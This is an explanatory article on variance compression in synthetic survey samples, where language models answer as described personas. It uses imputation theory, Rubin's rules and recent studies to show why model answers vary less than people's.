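# Variance compression when language models stand in for human respondents

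## Synthetic respondents and three kinds of spread

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a question as a described person would. A group of them is called a synthetic sample or, often, a "silicon sample". Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists use these samples instead of interviews, or before them, because the answers arrive within minutes and cost far less than fieldwork. The answers usually vary less than people's answers do, which is called variance compression. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports that AI estimates "understate the level of disagreement in public opinion". This is a serious flaw in a survey because the size of a minority and the width of an error bar both depend on how much answers vary.

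### From persona to sample

A synthetic sample starts with a persona, the description of a person that goes into the prompt. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, took their personas from the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the population in 28 countries. Each persona had 31 lines: the country, nine facts about the person's circumstances (age, schooling, how the household manages on its income) and 21 personal values with the person's own rating of each. Their example prompt describes a 47-year-old Polish woman in a small town who has paid work, copes on her present income and cares a good deal about nature. The question "How worried are you about climate change?" follows the description, with five options from "Not at all worried" to "Extremely worried" and an instruction to return one option and nothing else.

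The model then computes how probable each possible continuation of the text is, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw; at temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely continuation. A short program converts the chosen words into a number from 1 to 5. Each call starts with no memory of the previous one. Suchecki and Florès used this method to put 15 questions to 14,000 personas with each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, producing about 210,000 answers per model. Because every persona copied one real respondent, they could compare each synthetic answer with that person's actual answer.

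The online notes *synthetic respondents* distinguish between reproducing how a group's answers are distributed (for example, Republicans aged 30 to 45 on immigration) and predicting what a particular person would answer. Systems built to predict a particular person's answers are called "digital twins", and their prompts usually include much more about the person than a few demographic facts.

The idea goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short backstories taken from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had it fill in the missing answers. According to the review *AI-generated survey data*, the synthetic answers on presidential vote choice in three elections correlated between 0.90 and 0.94 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. That early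 result launched the field, but later work has made it look less secure. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-examined another part of the same paper, which compared how answers to different questions are related in the human and the synthetic data. Across 66 defensible ways of setting up the simulation, the correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A single published success is therefore weak evidence of how well another set-up will perform.

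### Who uses them, and for what

Demand for synthetic respondents comes largely from business. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists start-ups (some valued at around a billion dollars), polling companies, consultancies and Fortune 500 firms among those working with synthetic data, and Cummins names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics as sellers of synthetic participants or panels. A typical market-research job is to find out which of several product ideas people would buy. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2025 test of this kind that PyMC Labs ran with Colgate-Palmolive. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the synthetic respondents' rankings of the concepts agreed with people's rankings nearly as well as people's rankings agree with themselves.

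The record is weaker in opinion research. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave models the demographic and political traits of real people and compared the output with answers from 1,500 US adults. Smith and five colleagues at Pew (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covered 14 US Senate races in November 2026 and put the typical error on the margin between the two parties at 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of people and so has an interest in this result, but nobody can adjust the election results it used as a benchmark.

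The least contested use of synthetic respondents is testing a draft questionnaire. A designer can run it past a few hundred of them to find confusing items before paying for interviews. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends the method and recommends it for now in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false alarm. AI developers do something related when they have models label which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, then use the labels in place of human judgments to train other models. Often no one involved thinks of this as a survey.

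Professional bodies have responded with guidance. ESOMAR, the international association of the market-research industry, publishes 20 questions for buyers of AI-based services, and in 2025 it added guidance on synthetic data. One of the 20 questions asks the seller to explain the role of AI in simple, non-technical terms. Toluna's reply, in its *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025), lists the generation of synthetic data alongside fraud detection, translation and the coding of open-ended answers. In May 2026 AAPOR, the US association of opinion researchers, published *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), which proposes a standard form of disclosure. Disclosure helps only buyers who know what to look for. Suchecki and Florès observe that sellers and researchers have mostly validated synthetic samples by comparing their totals and averages with human ones,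 but an average can match even when the synthetic answers have lost nearly all the disagreement found among the human ones.

### Three kinds of spread

"Spread" can mean at least three things here, and claims about synthetic samples often slide from one to another. A small invented example keeps them apart. Ten people answer the climate question, with 1 for "not at all worried" and 5 for "extremely worried":

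1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5

**How much people differ.** The mean of the ten answers is 3. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, about 1.1 scale points, and is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean. The SD ratio is the SD of the synthetic answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the two sets have the same spread, and a ratio below 1 means the synthetic answers are compressed.

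This variance has two parts. Suppose five of the ten people fit one persona and answered 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, while the other five fit another and answered 2, 3, 3, 4, 5. The group means are 2.6 and 3.4, and the difference between them gives a between-persona variance of 0.16. The disagreement inside each group, the within-persona variance, is 1.04, and the two add up to 1.2. Most of the disagreement is therefore among people who fit the same persona. These invented proportions are close to those found in real data. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, 31 attributes predicted only about 17% of the variance in real people's worry about climate change.

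**How much one persona's answer changes when the model is asked again.** A model given the first persona three times may return 3, 3 and 4. The description is the same each time, but the model draws each answer at random from the same probabilities. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the climate question three times for each of 1,000 personas and got three identical answers for 80% of them. They call this variation "within-persona variance", which is easy to confuse with the disagreement among people who share a description.

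The two would coincide if the model's probabilities matched the shares of such people who choose each answer. For the first persona in the example, the model would have to give 40% to answer 3 and 20% each to answers 1, 2 and 4. Three draws would then be as good as answers from three strangers with the same description. The procedure doesn't guarantee this match, and a model that puts 90% on answer 3 will keep returning 3 in most draws, however many are taken.

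People also answer the same question differently on different days, which accounts for some of the human spread. Anthis and colleagues cite a study that allowed for this. Its simulations of 1,052 interviewed Americans predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

**The uncertainty of an estimate** is how much it would vary from sample to sample. A pollster who estimates a country's mean worry from one sample would get a slightly different mean from another. With a simple random sample, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If 1,000 people answered in the same proportions as the ten above, the standard error would be 1.1 divided by 31.6, or about 0.035. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side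 of the mean, in this case from 2.93 to 3.07.

The "95%" describes the method for computing the interval. If the pollster drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true mean. Coverage is the share that actually do. If a method for computing 95% intervals has only 60% coverage, its intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

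A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the mean without changing how much people disagree. With 100,000 respondents, the interval in the example shrinks to less than a hundredth of a point either side of 3. Synthetic respondents are so cheap that anyone can generate 100,000 of them within a day. The formula will then give a tiny interval, but it assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the population of interest, and the synthetic answers are draws from a model.

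### Right mean, wrong spread, and the reverse

Increasing the sample size also does not reduce bias, the gap between the truth and what a procedure gives on average. Anthis and colleagues use the word differently, to mean systematic inaccuracy about particular social groups. They distinguish this from a lack of diversity, because a simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and still make each group too uniform. Bias in the statistical sense can affect any estimate, including the national average, and can vary a great deal by question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one synthetic system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

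Bias and compression are separate faults, and either can occur alone. Here are the ten people again with two invented synthetic samples:

| | Answers | Mean | SD | SD ratio | 95% interval if 1,000 answered in these proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.93 to 3.07 |
| Sample A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 2.97 to 3.03 |
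| Sample B | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 1.10 | 1 | 3.93 to 4.07 |

Sample A has the right mean, so a check of the mean alone would pass it. But it has no respondents at either end of the scale, and its interval is less than half as wide as the human one. The narrow interval does no harm while its centre is exactly right. If the centre moves by a twentieth of a point, to 3.05, the interval no longer contains the true value of 3, though one of the human width still would. Sample B has exactly the human standard deviation, but its mean is a full point too high on worry. If the true mean is 3, the coverage of its intervals is practically zero, and adding respondents only narrows them around the wrong number.

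Both cases occur in real data. On satisfaction with life, Suchecki and Florès found GPT-5-mini's mean within 0.02 human standard deviations of the human mean, but their variances give an SD ratio of only 0.68. On whether people mostly try to be helpful, Gemini's answers were slightly more spread out than people's, with an SD ratio of about 1.05, but their mean was half a human standard deviation too trusting. Gemini's answers also bunched more, with the most common answer making up 39% of its replies and 20% of people's. The standard deviation can miss this bunching because it measures how far answers lie from the mean. On the same question, GPT-5-mini got both the mean and the spread wrong, with a mean a full standard deviation too high and an SD ratio of 0.70.

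Which fault is worse depends on what the model is used for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. Someone forecasting vote totals can use any model that gets the totals right, but someone measuring how divided a country is needs the model to get the spread of opinion right.

When a question has only two options, errors in the mean and the variance are harder to separate, because the share p choosing one option also determines the variance, p(1 − p). If 60% of people vote yes, the variance is 0.24. A synthetic sample with 90% yes votes has the wrong share and a variance of only 0.09. A sample with 40% yes votes also has a variance of 0.24, so its SD ratio is exactly 1 even though its majority is for the wrong side.

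## Why a best guess is a poor substitute for a missing answer

Survey researchers had to fill in missing answers long before language models existed, because some respondents skip the question about income and others break off halfway. Imputation means filling these gaps so that analyses of the completed data remain valid. Statisticians found that filling each gap with the best guess for that person usually makes a bad dataset, because best guesses vary less than the answers they replace. A synthetic respondent's answer is also a filled-in value, so imputation theory can explain how variation is lost and what a valid replacement would need.

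### Why answers go missing

How well an analyst can fill in a missing answer depends on why it is missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. Stef van Buuren explains the resulting categories in a textbook section, *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, with a weighing scale as the main example.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. The people a pollster didn't draw in a random sample are also missing completely at random, so those in the sample can represent them.

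Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of being missing is the same within groups defined by the observed data. The name is misleading because that chance can differ widely between groups. Suppose a survey has 500 young and 500 old people, and 70% of the young and 40% of the old support a policy, or 55% overall. If 200 of the young and 400 of the old answer, support among those who answered is 50%. But if people who skipped the question have the same views, on average, as those in their age group who answered it, an analyst can fill in the missing answers separately for each group and recover the 55%.

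Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if their chance of being missing depends on something nobody recorded, such as the missing answer itself. In Van Buuren's example from opinion research, people with weaker opinions respond less often. In the invented survey, suppose 80% of opponents answer in both age groups but only 40% of supporters do. Filling in the missing answers by age now gives about 39% support instead of 55%, and the analyst can't detect the error from the recorded answers alone. The analyst can look for more data on why people didn't answer, or test how much the result changes under several assumptions.

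### Filling in the mean

The simplest sensible way to fill in a missing answer is to use the average answer of similar people, which statisticians call conditional-mean or regression imputation. Suppose a score has a variance of 100, and people's profiles (age, party, schooling and so on) explain 20 of it. The other 80 is variation among people who share a profile. If an analyst fills in every score with the mean for that person's profile, people with the same profile all get the same score and the 80 disappears. The variance is then 20, the standard deviation falls from 10 to about 4.5, and the SD ratio is 0.45.

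This calculation works for any profile. When every answer is a profile mean, the SD ratio is the square root of the share of variance that the profile explains:

| Share the profile explains | SD ratio after filling in means |
|---|---|
| 17% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

The 17% in the top row is Suchecki and Florès's figure for worry about climate change. Replacing missing answers with means is harmless only when a respondent's profile nearly determines the answer, which is rare for opinions.

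The loss of variance also grows with the share of answers that are filled in. If half the scores are real and half are profile means, the variance is about 60. In *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, van Buuren replaces the ozone readings missing on 24% of days with the overall mean, and the standard deviation falls from 33 to 28.7. A synthetic sample is the extreme case because it contains no real answers.

Replacing missing answers with the mean leaves the estimated mean unbiased when the answers are missing completely at random. But filling gaps with best guesses distorts the relationships between variables. In the score example, the correlation between real scores and the profile's predictions is 0.45, and in the filled-in data it is exactly 1. This is over-determination, meaning that the profile explains far more of the filled-in answers than of the real ones. Van Buuren calls regression imputation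 and its machine-learning successors "probably the most dangerous" of the simple fixes, because the results look so orderly.

Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, measured how filling in missing values with predictions affects later analyses. With half of one variable missing, this produced a regression slope of about 1.5 when the true slope was 1. In a second test, which estimated the point below which the lowest tenth of values lie, two popular methods that fill in predictions did worse than ignoring the missing values. Estimates about the ends of a distribution suffer most because a predicted mean is rarely an extreme value.

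### Adding the disagreement back

To restore the lost variance, the analyst fills in each missing score with the profile mean plus a random residual, drawn from the differences between real scores and their profile means. In the example, these residuals have a variance of 80. The filled-in scores then have a variance of 20 + 80 = 100, the same as the real scores, and their correlation with the profile's predictions returns to 0.45. In Näf's slope test, adding residuals lowered the estimate from 1.5 to about 1.03.

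In ordinary imputation, the software estimates the size of the residuals from the people who did answer, but getting the size right isn't always enough. One of van Buuren's filled-in ozone levels came out negative, and the method gave every prediction the same amount of noise, although the real readings were more scattered at some levels of sunshine than at others. On a five-point opinion scale, a bell-shaped residual could produce an answer of 6.2. A common way around this is predictive mean matching, which copies the value of a real respondent with a similar predicted score (Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson, 2026, *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching*), so each filled-in answer is one that somebody gave.

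### Why accuracy picks the wrong method

Adding random residuals is the valid method, but it scores worse on accuracy because it makes individual guesses less accurate on average. The usual measure for numerical answers is the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between a guess and the truth. In the score example, the profile mean misses by the person's own residual, so the errors have a variance of 80 and the RMSE is 8.9. When the analyst adds a random residual, the guess misses by the difference between two unrelated residuals. Their variances add up to 160, which raises the RMSE by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41%, to 12.6.

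A simulation in *2.6 Imputation is not prediction* also shows that more accurate imputed values can lead to worse estimates. Over 1,000 runs, regression imputation had an RMSE of 0.725, and the version with random residuals had an RMSE of 1.025, almost exactly √2 times as high. But only regression imputation gave a biased slope and confidence intervals that were too short.

The same happens with multiple-choice answers. Suppose 60% of the people with some profile would answer yes and 40% no. Always filling in yes is right 60% of the time but erases the minority. Drawing yes and no at the true rates preserves the split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) warns that judging by accuracy alone favours fill-ins that are too deterministic. That warning applies to any vendor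 who advertises how often a digital twin matches the person it models.

Accuracy is still the right goal when someone needs to know what one particular person will say. For a dataset, van Buuren's criterion in *2.5 How to evaluate imputation methods* is whether it supports valid inferences, meaning unbiased estimates and confidence intervals with their stated coverage. Näf recommends a test that keeps the practical appeal of checking against hidden answers. The tester deletes some known values, fills in each one many times, and scores each set of draws against the true value. The score rewards a well-placed spread of draws, so a method cannot get the best score by repeating its best guess.

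### Counting the uncertainty

Adding residuals restores the spread of the data, but the error bars are still too narrow. Suppose only 250 of the 1,000 people in a survey answered, and the analyst filled in the other 750 scores. A standard formula applied to the completed data treats all 1,000 scores as real answers and gives a standard error of 10 divided by the square root of 1,000, or 0.32. But almost all the information comes from the 250 people who answered, so the real standard error is about 0.63. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true mean only about 67% of the time.

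Multiple imputation, which Rubin set out in a 1987 book, deals with this by filling in the data several times. The analyst makes m completed datasets with different random draws, runs the same analysis on each, and combines the results by what are known as Rubin's rules. The combined estimate is the average of the m estimates. Its variance is

T = U + (1 + 1/m)B

Here U, the within-imputation variance, is the average of the squared standard errors that the ordinary formula gives for each dataset. B, the between-imputation variance, is the variance of the m estimates. *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works* splits the total variance into three sources: U comes from having only a sample of the population, B from the missing values in that sample, and B/m from having made only m datasets rather than infinitely many. U and B both describe the uncertainty of an estimate, whereas within-persona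 and between-persona variance describe the spread of people's answers.

Suppose five completed datasets give estimates of 52, 55, 49, 54 and 50, and U is 4. The average estimate is 52. The squared differences from it are 0, 9, 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 26. Dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 6.5. Then T = 4 + 1.2 × 6.5 = 11.8, and the standard error is √11.8, or about 3.4. An analyst who had filled in the data once would have reported a standard error of √4 = 2. The 95% interval runs from about 44 to 60, while a single imputation centred on 52 would have given 48 to 56. If 11.8 is the true variance, the shorter interval contains the right value only about 75% of the time.

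In this example, (1 + 1/m)B makes up 66% of T. By van Buuren's rule of thumb, anything above half means the imputation model influences the result more than the analysis does. Making more imputed datasets barely reduces the standard error, which is still about 3.3 with 50 datasets and the same B. Extra datasets reduce only the B/m part of T, and B itself still reflects the uncertainty about the missing people.

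### Proper and improper draws

Rubin's rules work only if B is large enough, and random residuals alone do not ensure that. Suppose 25 people with a certain profile answered and 1,000 with the same profile did not. The residual standard deviation is the square root of 80, or about 8.9, so the profile mean estimated from the 25 answers has a standard error of 8.9/5, or about 1.8. For each dataset, the analyst fills in the 1,000 missing scores by adding fresh residuals to that same estimated mean. The residuals nearly cancel out, so the average of the filled-in scores varies by only about 0.3 between datasets, and B does not include the uncertainty of 1.8 about the profile mean.

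Proper imputation fixes this by adding a step. For each dataset, the software first draws a new profile mean and residual variance from the range of values that are plausible given the 25 answers, then draws the individual scores. The filled-in averages now differ by about 1.8 between datasets, as they should. Rubin's formal definition requires that, over repeated patterns of missing data, the combined estimate and U both match on average what the complete sample would have given, and that B is large enough to cover the actual variation in the combined estimate. The definition does not mention this two-step procedure, and an imputation method can meet its conditions for one quantity, such as a mean, and fail them for another.

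Statisticians disagree about how much properness matters. Näf points out that some of the best modern methods are improper in Rubin's sense, and that Rubin's rules then tend to give intervals that are too short. Näf would rather keep the methods and replace the rules with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data with replacement, imputes it, computes the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Little theory supports this approach yet. In Näf's test of the lowest tenth, with 2,000 cases, the bootstrap intervals had the desired coverage for three good methods. For a method that filled in predictions, coverage was 45.5%, because the intervals were in the wrong place.

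Even proper draws usually rely on an assumed model form, such as which variables to include. *Accounting for model uncertainty in multiple imputation under complex sampling* (Goh and Kim, 2019) showed that choosing the single best model and then imputing under it understates the variance. Goh and Kim instead drew a model at random for each dataset, giving better-supported models a higher probability, and then drew the missing values under that model. Differences between the models then contribute to B. This works when real answers exist to determine how plausible each model is.

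### When the imputer and the analyst disagree

The person who fills in missing data is often not the person who analyses it. A statistical agency may impute missing values in a public file that hundreds of researchers then use for purposes the agency did not foresee. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, introduced the word "uncongenial" for an analysis that cannot be derived from the model used to make the imputations.

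Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, define congeniality by two conditions. First, the analyst's estimate and its variance must match what some Bayesian model (one that turns data into probabilities for the unknown quantity) would give for complete data. Second, that model must predict the missing values exactly as the imputer's model does. When both hold, Rubin's rules give the answer the analyst would have reached directly from the incomplete data. The conditions are easy to break. An imputer and analyst who both assume a bell curve are congenial if the analyst computes the mean, but switching to the median to guard against outliers breaks congeniality, because the median is the natural estimate for a differently shaped curve.

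Uncongeniality often does little harm, and sometimes it only makes intervals wider than necessary. But intervals can be too narrow when the analyst studies an interaction that the imputer left out, such as whether age matters more among members of one party than another. They can be too wide when the imputer used information that the analyst did not. Yu and colleagues give examples of both, and in some of their simulations the coverage of intervals from Rubin's rules was up to 23 percentage points below the intended 95%. An alternative variance formula mostly brought coverage closer to 95% in larger samples, but they stress that a better variance formula does not correct bias from a wrong imputation model. Xie and Meng derive simple rules that guarantee coverage under any degree of uncongeniality, but only if the imputer's model is approximately valid.

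Synthetic samples are prone to a severe form of this. If the software puts each question to the model in a separate call, only the persona connects a respondent's answers. Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variance of each of two answers, as it would in a faithful sample. The correlation between the answers can then be at most 0.2, even if it is 0.5 among real people, because nothing else that links a person's two answers carries over from one call to the next. An analyst would get the wrong correlation even if the mean and spread of each set of answers were exactly right.

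### A survey in which every answer is missing

In imputation terms, a synthetic sample is a survey with known profiles and no answers. The answers are formally missing completely at random, because every person's answer has the same 100% chance of being missing. That classification doesn't help here, because it is useful only when some people have answered and can stand in for those who did not.

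The model's training text is the nearest thing to observed data, but the people who wrote it are not a random sample of the public. If people with weak opinions write about them less, those opinions are missing not at random, the same gap that van Buuren describes for opinion surveys. Imputation software also estimates profile means and residuals from answers to the same question in the same survey, whereas developers train a language model to predict text and then to be useful to its users. There is therefore no statistical guarantee that the model's average answer for a persona is right or that its draws vary as much as people's answers do.

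The two simple fill-in methods have close counterparts in language model sampling. For a multiple-choice question, temperature zero amounts to filling in a best guess. At higher temperatures, the model's probabilities serve as the random residual, which is too small if they are too concentrated. Suppose a model gets every persona's mean right in the score example, but the standard deviation of its draws around each mean is half that of people's answers. The within-persona variance falls from 80 to 20 and the total from 100 to 40. The SD ratio is then 0.63, and the persona explains half of the variance instead of a fifth.

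The usual set-up does not perform proper imputation. As Holtdirk and colleagues note, language models do not redraw the parameters of their imputation model, so the results leave out uncertainty about that model. Each new answer is another draw from the same fixed probabilities. This is like adding new residuals to a single mean estimated from 25 people, except that here no 25 people were surveyed.

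### The rule for fully synthetic data

Statisticians had considered samples with no real answers in them before. In 1993 Rubin suggested that agencies protect respondents' privacy by publishing entirely synthetic records in place of confidential ones, as van Buuren recounts in *12.3 Other applications*. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, supplied the method for analysing them. The agency fits a model to its real survey, uses it to simulate m copies of the whole population, and releases a random sample from each. The variance of the combined estimate is

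T = (1 + 1/m)B − U

The rule for fully synthetic data subtracts U, while the rule for missing data adds it, because the two kinds of dataset share different things. When an analyst fills gaps in one survey, all m datasets contain the same real people, so B does not include the variation due to who was sampled, and U has to be added. With fully synthetic data, each dataset is a new sample from a newly simulated population, so the estimates differ both because the populations differ and because each sample differs from its own population. On average, B is therefore the variance between populations plus U. Only the variance between populations reflects what the agency doesn't know about the real population, so the rule subtracts U. It then adds B/m because m is finite.

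The choice of rule affects the standard error. If the estimates 52, 55, 49, 54 and 50, again with U = 4, came from five fully synthetic samples, T would be 7.8 − 4 = 3.8 and the standard error would be 1.9, compared with 3.4 under the missing-data rule. Reiter later derived a separate rule for partially synthetic data, in which an agency replaces only some of the values it collected.

The rule for fully synthetic data depends on the agency drawing new parameters for each simulated population. These draws carry the real sample's uncertainty into the synthetic data, because the size of the real survey limits how much they can vary. A small survey leaves the parameters uncertain, so the simulated populations differ a lot and B comes out well above U.

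Now replace the agency's model with a fixed generator, such as one language model with one prompt and one temperature. Let its answers have mean g and variance s². A researcher generates m samples of n independent answers each, with fresh personas every time. All the samples come from the same unchanging population, so their means differ only by the luck of the draw:

1. The squared standard error of each sample mean is s²/n, so U is about s²/n.
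2. The sample means vary around g with variance s²/n, so B is also about s²/n, which is U.
3. Putting B = U into the rule gives T = (1 + 1/m)U − U = U/m.

The researcher can make U/m as small as desired by generating more samples. As m grows, T shrinks to zero and the interval narrows to g, the generator's mean. The calculation doesn't use the true population mean, so T is the same whether the generator is wrong by half a scale point or by three.

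Even a very small error in the generator's mean makes the intervals unreliable. Suppose each sample has 1,000 answers with a variance of 100, so that U = 0.1, and the generator's mean is off by 0.2, a fiftieth of a standard deviation. With 5 samples, T is about 0.02, and a 95% interval based on it has about 71% coverage. Coverage falls to about 19% with 20 samples and to practically zero with 100.

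In practice the rule often fails visibly before that. B fluctuates around U from run to run, and T is negative whenever B falls a little below U. With a fixed generator this happens in about half of all runs. Because a variance cannot be negative, a negative T is a useful warning that the samples contain no measurable uncertainty about the generator.

Many researchers keep one set of personas and ask the model about each of them several times. If they apply Rubin's missing-data rule to the answers, the total variance T depends only on the number of personas and the generator's own spread, so it too would be the same if the generator's mean were wrong. The rule seems the natural choice when the personas come from a random sample of real people, because the data then look like an ordinary survey with all its answers missing. For 1,000 personas in the score example, even with draws that vary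 as much as people do, U is 100/1,000 = 0.1 and B is only 80/1,000 = 0.08, because the differences between personas stay the same from one round to the next. T is about 0.2 with five rounds and does not shrink to zero as rounds are added.

Agreement between repeated draws is therefore no evidence that they are right. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) gives an example from a quiz-style test of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Asked what "AFC" stands for without the accompanying passage about American football, the model gave a version of "Asian Football Confederation" in every draw, when the right answer was "American Football Conference".

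## How much spread is lost, and which part

Researchers measure variance compression by giving a model the profiles of real survey participants and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of the participants' own. Some synthetic samples keep nearly all of the human variance and others almost none. Splitting the variance into between-persona and within-persona parts helps reconcile these results, because models often make the between-persona part too large and the within-persona part far too small.

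### The total spread

In an early large test in 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the age, race, education, income, party and ideology of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and had it answer as each of them 30 times. It rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average rating fell within one human standard deviation of the human average, which is a generous standard. But the ratings varied too little, especially those of racial and religious groups. Among participants who identify with a party, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one averaged about 55 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. The model's gap averaged about 60 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, an SD ratio of 0.51. A researcher who used the model's standard deviation to plan a survey would recruit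 far too few people.

Compression can be more severe than this in much newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, against the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona combined 14 demographic facts, including age, religion, ethnicity and schooling. Eight questions asked about the effects of immigration, and 19 asked how justifiable acts such as tax evasion or divorce are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Lam and colleagues generated 30 synthetic respondents per person at temperature 1, once with the questions split across several calls and once with all of them in a single call.

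The synthetic means differed from the human ones by an average of 0.40 human standard deviations with several calls and 0.37 with a single call. The spread was much further off. Synthetic standard deviations averaged 24% of the human ones with several calls and 23% with a single call, and a ratio of 0.24 leaves about 6% of the variance. On eight questions, the synthetic standard deviation was 0.00 to two decimals in both versions. One of these asked about claiming government benefits to which one isn't entitled. Human answers had a mean of 2.51 and a standard deviation of 2.20, but practically every synthetic respondent answered 1.

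Homosexuality was the main exception. Its SD ratio was 0.70 with several calls and 0.66 with one. (Lam and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the variance, but they are ratios of standard deviations, so the synthetic answers kept a little under half of the variance.) They suggest that the model recognises homosexuality as the one moral issue still in dispute in Singapore. But Singaporeans' answers about the death penalty had the same standard deviation, 2.99, and the SD ratio for that question was only 0.21. The spread on homosexuality may instead have come from differences between the personas, which included religion, age and schooling. A model can link these traits to views on homosexuality more easily than to views on the death penalty, though the study didn't test this explanation. Even on this question, the synthetic mean was wrong, at 5.05 with several calls compared with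 3.38 for humans.

Fourteen demographic facts say little about a person, so a richer persona might restore some of the lost spread. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea. Each digital twin was a language model whose prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

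The twins' answers still varied less than people's. They were also weak predictors of which people differed from the rest. Across participants, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. Personas with only 14 demographic facts reached 0.145, so hundreds of extra answers helped only a little. The twins' average answers missed the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from interviewing about ten people.

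The same twins had an accuracy of 0.748, despite a correlation of 0.197. Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Uniformly random answers scored 0.629, and a prompt with no personal information scored 0.734. A prompt with only demographic facts scored 0.746, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full twins' score. Almost all of the accuracy therefore came from knowing roughly how people in general answer each question.

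### Splitting the variance

Comparing total spread can't show whether the missing variation lies between differently described people or among people who share a description. Suchecki and Florès could separate the two because each of their 14,000 personas copied a real respondent. For each of the 15 questions, they used a regression to predict people's answers from the 31 attributes in the persona, then did the same for each model's answers. They always fitted the regression on four fifths of the respondents and predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, so memorising individuals couldn't improve the predictions. The variation the regression predicts estimates between-persona variance, and the remainder estimates within-persona variance.

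They expressed both parts as fractions of the variance of human answers to the same question. These are the averages over the 15 questions:

| | Explained by the persona | Unexplained | Total variance | SD ratio implied by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.78 |

Gemini's total variation is close to the human total because two large errors nearly cancel. The persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variation as it does among people, a surplus of 0.425. The unexplained variation is less than a third of its human size, a shortfall of 0.553. Together, these errors leave the total only 0.128 too low. GPT-5-mini has a smaller surplus and a larger shortfall, so its compression is easier to see in the total.

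A reader can roughly reconstruct the other columns from the share of a model's own variance that the persona explains. For Gemini, the persona explains 0.617, or 69.5% of the total, so the total is 0.617/0.695, or about 0.89, and 0.27 is unexplained. For GPT-5-mini the share is 73.1%, so the total is about 0.64 and 0.17 is unexplained. The published totals, 0.872 and 0.615, are slightly lower because Suchecki and Florès calculated each question separately before averaging, and a ratio of averages differs from an average of ratios. The shortcut is still accurate enough to work out the missing part when a seller publishes only headline figures.

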